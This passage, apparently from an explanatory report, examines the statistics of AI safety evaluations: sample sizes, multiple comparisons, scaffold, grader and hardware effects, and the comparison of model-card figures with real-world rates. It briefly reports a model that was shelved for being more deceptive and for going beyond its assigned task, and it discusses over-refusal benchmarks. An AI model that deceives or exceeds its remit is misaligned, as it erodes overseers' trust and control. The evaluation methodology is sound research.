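For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, this gives 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,670 prompts per version. Kaur gets the same figure, and 3,679 for a one-sided test. The one-sided figure is smaller because that test is only for an improvement, so its threshold is lower, at 1.645 standard errors.

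The test with 1,000 prompts had about a 25% chance of detecting a real halving of the rate, from 1% to 0.5%. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest change it had an 80% chance of detecting, was a fall from 1% to roughly 0.1%.

When failure rates are small, the number of prompts needed per version to detect a halving is about 47 divided by the old failure rate, so the test must be large enough for the old version to fail about 47 times. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would need about 47,000 prompts per version. A test of fixed size therefore becomes worse at comparing models as they get safer.

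Testing both versions on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives a formula based on the share of prompts on which the two models disagree. To detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82%, a developer needs 6,039 prompts for an unpaired comparison but 1,372 for a paired one if the models agree on 93% of them. By the same formula, if four out of five of the new version's failures are on prompts that the old one also fails, the developer would need about 2,200 shared prompts to detect the fall in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

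Kaur used simulation to estimate how well existing public tests would detect that fall. Across eight test suites, power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%:

| Test suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

These figures are close to what the formula gives for a one-sided test. To detect a decline as well, developers would need a two-sided test, which would lower the power of the largest suite to about 47%.

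The result depends heavily on Kaur's assumption of a 1% failure rate. At 8%, half of the eight suites have enough power to detect a halving. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test for over-refusal, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Developers' private tests can be much larger. Anthropic's tens of thousands of prompts per model would easily be enough to detect a halving in the overall rate. But if 20,000 prompts are split evenly over 16 policy areas, each area gets 1,250, and the power for any single area is again about 30%.

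### Twenty rows in a table

Release documents compare versions on many categories at once, and any of these comparisons can show a change by chance. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a change in any one category. With 20 independent categories, the chance of at least one false change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Half of the false changes are improvements, and the chance of at least one false improvement is about 40%.

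The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories, the threshold for each drops from 5% to 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false flag back to about 5%. But the correction also makes real changes harder to detect. A difference must exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96, so in a category with 4,670 prompts, the test has only a 41% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. The developer would need about 8,900 prompts in every category to bring that chance back to 80%.

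A developer reporting results for many categories may be tempted to emphasise the most striking change, even without a formal test. Suppose a card has 20 categories of 500 prompts each, and both versions have a true failure rate of 2% in every category. The standard error of the change in one category is 0.89 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the category with the largest improvement will typically show a fall of about 1.65 points, for instance from 2.8% to 1.2%. The developer could then announce that failures in that category had more than halved.

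The worst row will typically show the reverse, and a critic could say just as accurately that failures had more than doubled. The standard error of the change over all 10,000 prompts is only 0.2 points, so neither could claim a large change based on the total.

Real changes get exaggerated in the same way. In the test with 1,000 prompts, an observed fall had to be at least 0.76 points to count as significant, so a true fall of 0.5 points could reach that threshold only if chance inflated it by at least half. On average, the significant results would show a fall of about one point, twice the true fall. A developer who reports only the significant rows from small tests will overstate its gains even when every gain is real. Retesting the highlighted category on fresh prompts removes this bias, as it does for a training snapshot chosen by its score.

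### When the tests are related

The 64% assumes that chance errors in the 20 categories are independent. If they rise and fall together, the probability of at least one false flag is lower. The following figures assume the same correlation between every pair of categories:

| Correlation between chance errors | Chance of at least one false flag in 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.89 | 16% |
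| 1 | 5% |

Safety tests are certainly related in what they measure. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which published the work in August. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In their version, the probability that a model gives the answer a benchmark rewards is

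*P* = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)) )

where θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. This gave each model an ability score for each benchmark. The team then looked for a smaller number of underlying traits that could explain the scores of the 134 models with complete results.

One trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team calls the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though it says the data don't clearly show whether there are two traits or three. Models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness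 was almost unrelated to strictness.

If a new version is exactly as strict as the old one, the chance of at least one false flag across eight benchmarks is 34% (1 − 0.95⁸), provided their chance errors are independent. Chance errors on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are independent because the two benchmarks use different prompts. The 0.89 correlation is between models' abilities, not between chance errors, so it doesn't justify counting the eight benchmarks as about three tests and lowering the chance to 14% (1 − 0.95³). Chance errors are correlated when the categories share material, for instance when a developer translates the same requests into several languages or counts one answer in several rows.

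The correlation between abilities matters more for interpreting real changes. If a new version becomes slightly stricter, its scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench will probably both rise and its score on OR-Bench-Hard will probably fall. A developer could report the first two as separate safety gains, even though a single change in behaviour caused both of them and the increase in over-refusal. Averaging the three scores would partly hide the change, because the rises and the fall partly cancel. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

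Even one row can combine several behaviours. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, 2026) analysed 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench prompts and found that no single trait explained them well. A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out answers better than any one-trait model they tried. A new version could therefore have the same HarmBench score as the old one because it got better at refusing dangerous requests and worse at protecting copyright.

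Stewart and colleagues also show how to correct for many comparisons without assuming that they are independent. They tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behaved differently on particular prompts after matching them for overall refusal ability. Testing each of the 398 prompts at the 5% level would produce about 20 false flags if there were no real differences. So they simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer made no difference, and set the cutoff from the largest statistic that appeared by chance.

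A developer comparing two versions on shared prompts could similarly swap or keep the two versions' answers to each prompt at random, recalculate every row, and record the largest change, measured in standard errors. After several thousand repetitions, the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the threshold for the real table. If the developer swaps all the answers to a prompt and its translations together, the shuffled tables preserve the correlations between rows. The threshold is then lower than Bonferroni's when the rows are closely related and about the same when they aren't.

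### Google's reported changes

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports how much the violation rate, the share of answers that broke Google's safety policies, changed from Gemini 2.0 Flash. For text, the rate was 4.1 percentage points higher in the April preview and 8.7 points higher in the version for general release. For answers about images, it was 9.6 and 12.9 points higher. The card gives neither the rates themselves nor the number of prompts, which makes it difficult to check whether these changes are larger than the noise.

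Readers can easily misunderstand the change if they aren't given the rates. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the preview as producing "4.1% more unsafe text". A rise of 4.1 percentage points would mean 82% more unsafe text if the old rate was 5%, but only about a fifth more if it was 20%.

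Later cards report improvements in the same format. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that text violations fell by 3.1 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card reports a further fall of 3.9 points, and the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card reports another of 1.35 points and a fall of 5.45 points on a multilingual test. Readers can't safely add these up, because Google updates its tests and warned in the 2025 card that its results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

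A reader can still calculate how many prompts each claim would need. The table gives the number of prompts per version at which the 95% interval for the observed change would just exclude zero, assuming independent prompts and a separate set for each version. A developer planning a test with 80% power would need about twice as many.

| Model and test | Change in violation rate | Prompts needed if the old rate was 10% | Prompts needed if the old rate was 20% |
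|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview, text | +4.1 points | 480 | 780 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash general release, text | +8.7 points | 120 | 190 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | −3.1 points | 620 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, multilingual | +0.1 points | 690,000 | 1.2 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, text | −3.9 points | 370 | 750 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, text | −1.35 points | 3,600 | 6,600 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, multilingual | −5.45 points | 170 | 370 |

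A few hundred prompts would be enough to distinguish Gemini 3.6 Flash's 5.45-point multilingual improvement from chance, though it would take more if some were translations of the same request. For the rate to fall that far, the previous model must have broken policy on at least 5.45% of the prompts. The 1.35-point improvement on text is more doubtful, because distinguishing it from chance would take several thousand prompts or considerable overlap between the two versions' failures. The 0.1-point rise in Gemini 3 Flash's violation rate is almost certainly too small for any practical test to confirm, yet Google labels it "non-egregious", as if it were a real decline in safety.

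The 8.7-point rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash is very unlikely to be sampling error unless the test was tiny. In its defence, Google says that it expects variation in its automated tests, that its staff reviewed the flagged answers, and that the model showed "similar safety performance" to Gemini 2.0 Flash in a separate test on held-out prompts.

Google doesn't say how large the expected variation is, so readers can't tell whether it explains the result. The review is more informative. It found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious, and that the non-egregious ones were mostly explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. But Google groups the grader's mistakes with real, mild violations and doesn't say how many there were of each. The older model's flagged answers presumably included false positives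 too, so the review explains the rise only if false positives became more common in the new model. On the held-out test, "similar" could mean a difference of several points if the test was small.

Google's account is still plausible. Google trained the model to follow instructions more closely, and its score for following them safely rose by 33.5 points, so the model may well have become more willing to write suggestive or hateful fiction on request. That change in behaviour would be larger than the noise, though people could reasonably disagree about how harmful it was.

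### One model, better and worse

Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 include margins of error, so a reader can calculate confidence intervals for the differences between models. The intervals below are for the rate of harmless answers to single harmful requests. They are based on the assumptions that each printed ± is a 95% margin of error and that the models' chance errors are independent.

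| Fable 5.1 compared with | Setting | Difference in harmless rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No system prompt | −2.42 points | −3.18 to −1.66 |
| Opus 5 | No system prompt | −1.67 points | −2.42 to −0.92 |
| Opus 5 | claude.ai | +0.99 points | +0.83 to +1.15 |
| Fable 5 | claude.ai | −0.01 points | −0.12 to +0.10 |

Fable 5.1 is clearly worse than Opus 5 in one setting and clearly better in the other, and on claude.ai it is almost indistinguishable from Fable 5. A headline could truthfully report a gain, a loss or no change, depending on the comparison. Anthropic describes the results as mixed and points out the decline without a system prompt, which is a fair summary.

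Anthropic also reports that most of the gap to Opus 5 comes from one of the 16 policy areas, illegal substances. If the areas had equal numbers of prompts, that area's rate would have to be at least 13 points lower to account for more than half of a 1.67-point gap. Averaging over the 16 areas makes a large problem in one area look like a small problem everywhere. Singling out the worst area makes the report more accurate here, because the overall decline is far too large to result from searching through 16 noisy results.

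Nearly all the uncertainty in the difference comes from the new model, Fable 5.1. Its margin of 0.73 points corresponds to an effective sample size of about 3,600, while Opus 5's margin of 0.16 points corresponds to about 53,000. If Anthropic calculated both margins in the same way, it could have narrowed the interval a good deal by testing Fable 5.1 more, but hardly at all by testing Opus 5 more.

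The child safety conversations are harder to interpret. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 84% of them (± 6) and Mythos 5 in 89% (± 5). Anthropic says the multi-turn results are within the margin of error when compared with recent models, and the interval for this difference, from a 13-point decline to a 3-point gain, includes zero. But it also includes a rise from 11% to 24% in the share of conversations with inappropriate responses. With margins this wide, the test has 80% power only for a decline of about 11 points or more. A real decline of five points would go undetected about three times out of four.

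In such cases, Anthropic can also consider what its policy experts noticed when they read the conversations. Across several areas, they saw that the new model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and that it seemed somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. In some child safety conversations, it accepted an academic or protective framing and gave specific detail about grooming tactics, though Anthropic judged that such detail was already available in protective literature. These observations don't measure a rate, but they make a real decline more plausible than the numbers alone do.

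A wide margin can also prevent a developer from showing that it has fixed a problem. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored six points higher than Mythos 5, but each score has a 14-point margin. The margin for the difference is therefore about 20 points, so the gain doesn't settle whether the model improved.

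On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Sampling error hardly matters for a difference this large, which a test with about two dozen independent prompts per version would have 80% power to detect. Better reasons to doubt the improvement are possible problems with the choice of prompts or the grading, and uncertainty about whether it appears in real use.

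### The cost of each mistake

If a developer announces a gain that is only noise, customers may remove their own safeguards, believing the model no longer needs them. The developer may also keep a training method that does nothing and build the next version on it. If the developer dismisses a real regression as noise, it releases a more harmful model and has no reason to look for the cause.

With the conventional 5% threshold and 80% power, a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and misses a real change of the planned size 20% of the time. That balance makes sense for a researcher claiming a discovery. But when the question is whether a new model is more dangerous, a missed regression may do much more harm than a false alarm, and Kaur's calculation of when to release a model accounts for this difference. A developer could apply the same reasoning by demanding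 strong evidence for a gain and acting on weaker evidence of a decline.

Investigating every weak sign of decline would produce too many false alarms. If a developer investigated every category whose decline had a one-sided *p*-value below 0.20, a table with 20 independent categories and no real change would trigger at least one investigation 99% of the time. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A workable compromise is to use the loose threshold only to decide which categories to test again, on enough fresh prompts to give a clear answer. The second test takes some computing and a short delay, but its results are not exaggerated by the selection of the worst categories from the first.

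Small regressions can also accumulate. Suppose a model's failure rate rises by 0.2 points with each of five releases, from 1% to 2%. If the developer compares each version with the previous one on 1,000 prompts, it has a 6% to 7% chance of flagging each increase, barely more than the false alarm rate. It could report "no significant change" five times while the failure rate doubled. Comparing the fifth release directly with the original would raise the chance of detecting the change to about 45% with 1,000 prompts and about 98% with 4,670.

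A finding of "no significant difference" is weak support for a claim that two versions are equally safe. Anthropic writes in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "performs comparably" to Opus 4.8 on usage policy, wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity tests. A developer can support such a claim statistically with an equivalence test, which checks whether two rates differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. The test usually requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie inside the margin. If both versions have a true failure rate of 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, the developer needs about 6,800 prompts per version for 80% power, more than are needed to detect a halving of the failure rate.

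In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more prone to deception than previous models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task.

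Both of those findings are comparisons between versions, so chance could have contributed to them. If chance produced the whole difference, OpenAI gave up a planned October release unnecessarily, but dismissing a real difference would have meant releasing a more deceptive model to the public. Given those risks, OpenAI could reasonably have shelved the model on evidence too weak to justify announcing an improvement. Jackson thinks the decision was probably right but objects that a private company made it. An outside body making such decisions would need the number of runs and failures behind each comparison, because "more prone to deception" could describe a difference of any size.

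## What moves a safety rate besides the choice of prompts?

The confidence intervals calculated so far cover only sampling error, with the system prompt, grader, question format and surrounding software held fixed. Another tester could reasonably choose differently and get a rate far outside the interval. Fable 5.1's harmlessness rate without a system prompt has a margin of 0.73 points, but the rate was 4.86 points higher when Anthropic added the system prompt from claude.ai.

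Physicists call this second kind of error systematic. *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, by Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, illustrates it with a ruler. Seryakov once bought two rulers whose centimetres differed. Someone who measures a cube several times gets slightly different lengths, and averaging them reduces this random error. But if the ruler's centimetres are too long, every measurement is wrong in the same direction, and repeating it doesn't help.

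Adding prompts therefore doesn't fix a systematic error, and it makes the interval more misleading. Suppose a model's true safety rate is 95%, but a lenient grader passes enough unsafe answers to bring the measured rate to 96% on average. With 500 independent prompts, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate about 79% of the time. This falls to 37% with 2,000 prompts and to below 1% with 8,000.

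Seryakov tested whether a small language model bets differently in poker depending on its opponent's name. With one male and one female name, the model looked sexist. With ten names, the bias seemed to depend on the particular name instead, since the model bet more aggressively against Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma. When Seryakov raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.7 to 1, the bias moved to different names and sometimes changed direction. Each name had 400 runs, so a shortage of data doesn't explain these changes.

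### The same model inside different software

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured shifts of this kind on a large scale. A scaffold is software that wraps a model in extra steps or tools, as many commercial products do, whereas most safety benchmarks test the model alone. Gringras tested six models: GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

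- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt
- multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it once
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each one separately and then combines the answers

The 2,617 test items came from four sources. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Gringras combined XSTest and OR-Bench into the fourth source, which tests whether a model refuses the right requests. After exclusions, such as empty answers and a batch from the wrong version of Gemini, 60,112 scored answers remained.

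A program scored about four-fifths of the answers by matching the chosen option to an answer key. Gemini 3 Flash judged the rest. To blind it, Gringras first removed the tested model's reasoning, traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the tested model.

Before collecting the data, Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. The table shows how many percentage points the safety rate changed relative to direct use, and marks the changes that passed the equivalence test.

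| Test | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (equivalent) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (equivalent) | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (equivalent) | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 (equivalent) | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 (equivalent) | −0.8 (equivalent) | −7.3 |

The first two scaffolds had small overall effects that were statistically significant but within the registered margin for equivalence to zero. Both results can hold because a large test can detect a difference too small to matter. But the overall figure for the multi-agent scaffold is misleading, since it combines a large loss on BBQ with gains on two other tests.

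Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA rate by 1 to 38 points, depending on the model. Much of this drop seems to occur because TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test and the scaffold's sub-questions usually left out the answer options. When Gringras traced 150 tasks, half of the original prompts contained options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-question prompts did. Restoring the options on a sample of TruthfulQA and BBQ questions recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

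A company that uses this scaffold would see the lower scores whatever the cause. But the drop is largely an artefact of the test if the question is whether the model itself has learned misconceptions.

The measured difference between two models can depend on the test setup, even when both are tested in the same one. Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 answered the same sycophancy questions through the same software in each setup. When asked directly, Opus 4.6 gave independent answers 49.0% of the time and Llama 4 11.0%, a difference of 38 points. Under map-reduce, the rates were 32.2% and 29.8%, a difference of 2.4 points.

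Gringras used Opus 4.6 as the main tool for building the test software, which could have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect. When Opus is excluded from the results, the overall map-reduce loss falls from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Each scaffold also has its own internal prompts, so the results apply to these particular versions, not to every product built on the same pattern.

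### Scoring rules that reverse a finding

The format of a question can change a safety rate as much as a scaffold does. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The safety rate rose from 94.3% with multiple choice to 99.2% with open-ended questions on BBQ, and from 33.7% to 53.3% on the sycophancy questions. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grader.

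The change of format also reversed a ranking. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% on the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% on the open-ended versions. With 70 questions, chance could explain either 15-point lead, but it is less likely to explain the 30-point swing between them.

An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords, contrary to the registered plan. When Gringras rescored the answers with the language model judge, four of five exploratory findings changed. DeepSeek's apparent loss of 14.2 points on a measure of how firmly it handled borderline requests became a gain of 3.6 points. The share of a set of intermediate answers classified as containing harmful information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. The fifth finding, a fall in over-refusal under map-reduce, was nearly the same, at 13.7 points instead of 15.3.

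Some scoring errors are simple bugs. One of Gringras's programs looked for a single capital letter as the model's chosen option, and it counted the pronoun "I" at the start of an answer as option I. Fixing the bug reduced the apparent difference between two commercial agent frameworks on a test of factual recall from 48 points to 15. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers, and an uncertainty interval would not have given anyone a reason to read them.

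Gringras repeated the analysis in 18 ways to see how far the main results depended on such choices. The 18 versions combined three selections of benchmarks, three of models and two treatments of answers that the program could not read. Map-reduce significantly reduced the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%. The multi-agent result was significant in 15 and the ReAct result in 12.

A broader exploratory set of 384 variants changed nine choices. Map-reduce was significantly harmful in 233 (91%) of the 256 variants that included it. The multi-agent scaffold did worse than direct use in the main analysis but significantly better in 74.2% of its exploratory variants. A developer reporting only one analysis could honestly have presented that scaffold as either slightly harmful or beneficial.

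These counts are useful for finding conclusions that depend on a debatable choice, such as how to treat unreadable answers. Under map-reduce, Opus lost 14.7 points on the multiple-choice tests when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and 10.7 points when they were left out. The counts are not probabilities, because the variants reuse the same answers and Gringras chose which variants to include.

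### The same prompt, asked again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model changes its answer to the same request. Four small open models each received 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start a model's random choices) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

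Most of these changes came from temperature and seed together. At a temperature of 1, changing only the seed altered the mark for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests. At a temperature of 0, where a model should always choose the most likely word, changing the seed still altered the mark for 4.9% to 12.0%. One likely cause is that rounding in the graphics chips can differ from run to run. One model, Qwen 2.5, gave identical text on all five runs for only 17.6% of requests.

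The grader, Haiku, was inconsistent too. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests at a temperature of 0, but Haiku gave mixed marks for 9 of those requests. The three-way marking also inflates the figures. On average across the models, 24.9% of requests received more than one mark, but this falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal and 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

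A safety rate is much more stable than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model most affected by the seed at temperature 1, imply a 95% margin of at most about two points for a rerun of the same 876 requests. At temperature 0, the margin would be under one point. Both margins assume that chance affects each request separately.

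The instability is also concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 80% of its answers received the same mark. By this definition, 89.3% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The mix of subjects in a test therefore affects how much its overall rate varies.

Larsen recommends collecting at least three answers to each prompt, and more at higher temperatures, so that the majority verdict is reliable. But for a safety rate, averaging the answers is better than taking the majority. A model that refuses a request 14 times out of 20 counts as safe by majority vote, even though it fails 30% of the time and someone who can retry would soon get the harmful answer. Larsen estimates that the median number of tries needed was two among the 454 combinations of model and request that produced any compliance.

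All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Larsen cautions that larger models may behave differently. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Changes in hardware and graders

The computer an AI agent works on can also affect its test results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measures this effect on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic gave the same Claude model the same tasks under six settings for memory and processing power, ranging from strict enforcement of the test's recommended amounts to no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

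Raising resources to three times the recommended amounts mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, while the score changed by no more than chance could explain. With resources above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points, although infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points. The agent could now use methods that needed more memory, so the resource limit had changed what the test measured. On another coding test, SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

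These coding scores don't show how far a safety rate would move. But developers also test agents for harmful actions in simulated workplaces, where a crash could make a model look safer. If the software stops before the agent can leak a file, a grader that looks only for leaks will record a harmless run. Anthropic points out that the effect of the infrastructure comes on top of the usual interval of 1 to 2 points on its coding scores.

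A new grader or a revised set of prompts can change a safety rate between releases even if the models behave identically. When two language models marked the same 35,005 answers for Larsen, one counted 87.0% as refusals and the other 80.4%. A developer that switched from the first grader to the second without rescoring its old model would report a 6.6-point fall caused only by the change of grader. Recent cards include some retesting. OpenAI reruns earlier models, and Anthropic reports results for both Claude Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8 on a new set of election conversations. Anthropic also updated its tracking and surveillance tests for the Claude Sonnet 5 card, so an older model's published score on those tests is no longer a fair baseline. After improving its method for detecting unintended solutions on a web-browsing test, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent score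 from 83.97% to 83.73%, but it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration.

### How a document could print this variation

The simplest addition is the range of safety rates across setups. Gringras proposes a Scaffold Safety Scorecard for model cards, which centers on a table with a row for each safety test and a column for each way of deploying the model. A second part gives the "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine equal to 1 divided by the fall in the safety rate. The 7.3-point loss under map-reduce therefore means one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 queries. The last part records whether the tester registered the plan, blinded the graders, checked their agreement and tried other analyses.

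The scorecard deliberately has no overall safety score. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether the score would be nearly useless or very good. The number needed to harm should also have an interval. It would run from about 12 to 16 for map-reduce and from about 83 to 500 for ReAct, where the estimate is 133. No developer had adopted the scorecard when Gringras revised the paper in October 2026.

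A developer could fill in such a table without repeating its whole test in every setup. About 430 independent prompts per setup would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the safety rate from 95% to 90%. The document would have to name the setups, because testing only similar ones would give a misleadingly narrow range.

A second option is to repeat the test unchanged and print both results. This would capture the randomness of the model, the grader and the hardware together, so developers wouldn't have to model each one separately. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus did this for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collecting 60,000 runs from three models in two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

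Two runs can reveal a serious problem, but they can also agree by luck, so they don't measure the variation well. Even with five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, if the scores follow a bell curve. Repeating a run also doesn't remove systematic error, because a lenient grader will be lenient each time.

The third option is to print a second interval beside the first, as physicists do for systematic error. Seryakov suggests varying each condition that shouldn't matter and recording how far the result moves. If the movements are independent, they can be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if a different grader moves a rate by 2 points and a different temperature moves it by 0.5, the combined figure is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.1 points. A document could then print 95% ± 1.0 (sampling) ± 2.1 (setup).

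The second figure would not be a 95% interval, since two graders are not a random sample of all possible graders. Seryakov calls estimating it "an art", and two careful testers could get different values. Where a condition matters too much to include in a margin, Seryakov proposes limiting the claim to the conditions tested. Anthropic similarly gives separate rates with and without the claude.ai system prompt, though a company that writes its own system prompt still can't look up the rate for its product.

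When comparing versions, a developer would do better to report the difference in each setup than to attach a wide margin to each model's rate. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 without a system prompt but better on claude.ai. Averaging the two differences would give a fall of about a third of a point, which describes neither setup.

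## Do reported safety changes appear after release?

Some reported safety changes appear after release and others don't, judging by OpenAI, the only developer that has published a comparison. When it moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers to its difficult test prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but disallowed sexual content in ChatGPT rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers. For hateful content, results improved both on the test and in ChatGPT.

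In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared test scores with rates from real use for four successive OpenAI models. They work at OpenAI and mainly wanted to test a different way of forecasting those rates.

### Replaying real conversations

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
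2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade each answer for every known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real answers and compare.

The researchers regenerated only one answer per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.

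The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The grader checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 covering disallowed content such as harassment and nine covering misaligned behaviour such as inventing facts. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

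### How often the difficult prompts got the direction right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the simulation with the difficult-prompt tests in OpenAI's system cards. According to the paper, the company also uses these tests for launch decisions. The tests cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, so three model changes give 27 comparisons.

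In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of these changes (54%), and the simulation correctly predicted 12 (92%). Williams and colleagues print these counts beside the percentages, so a reader can calculate the confidence intervals. The Wilson intervals are 29% to 77% for the difficult prompts and 67% to 99% for the simulation. The 13 comparisons involve only seven categories, so they are probably related, which would make both intervals too narrow.

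In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the difficult prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct against 8.

The table shows the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed. The last two columns give flagged answers per 100,000.

| Category and models | Unsafe on difficult prompts | Simulation | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
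| Extremism, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 1.9 to 1.3 | 2.0 to 0.8 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 4.6 |
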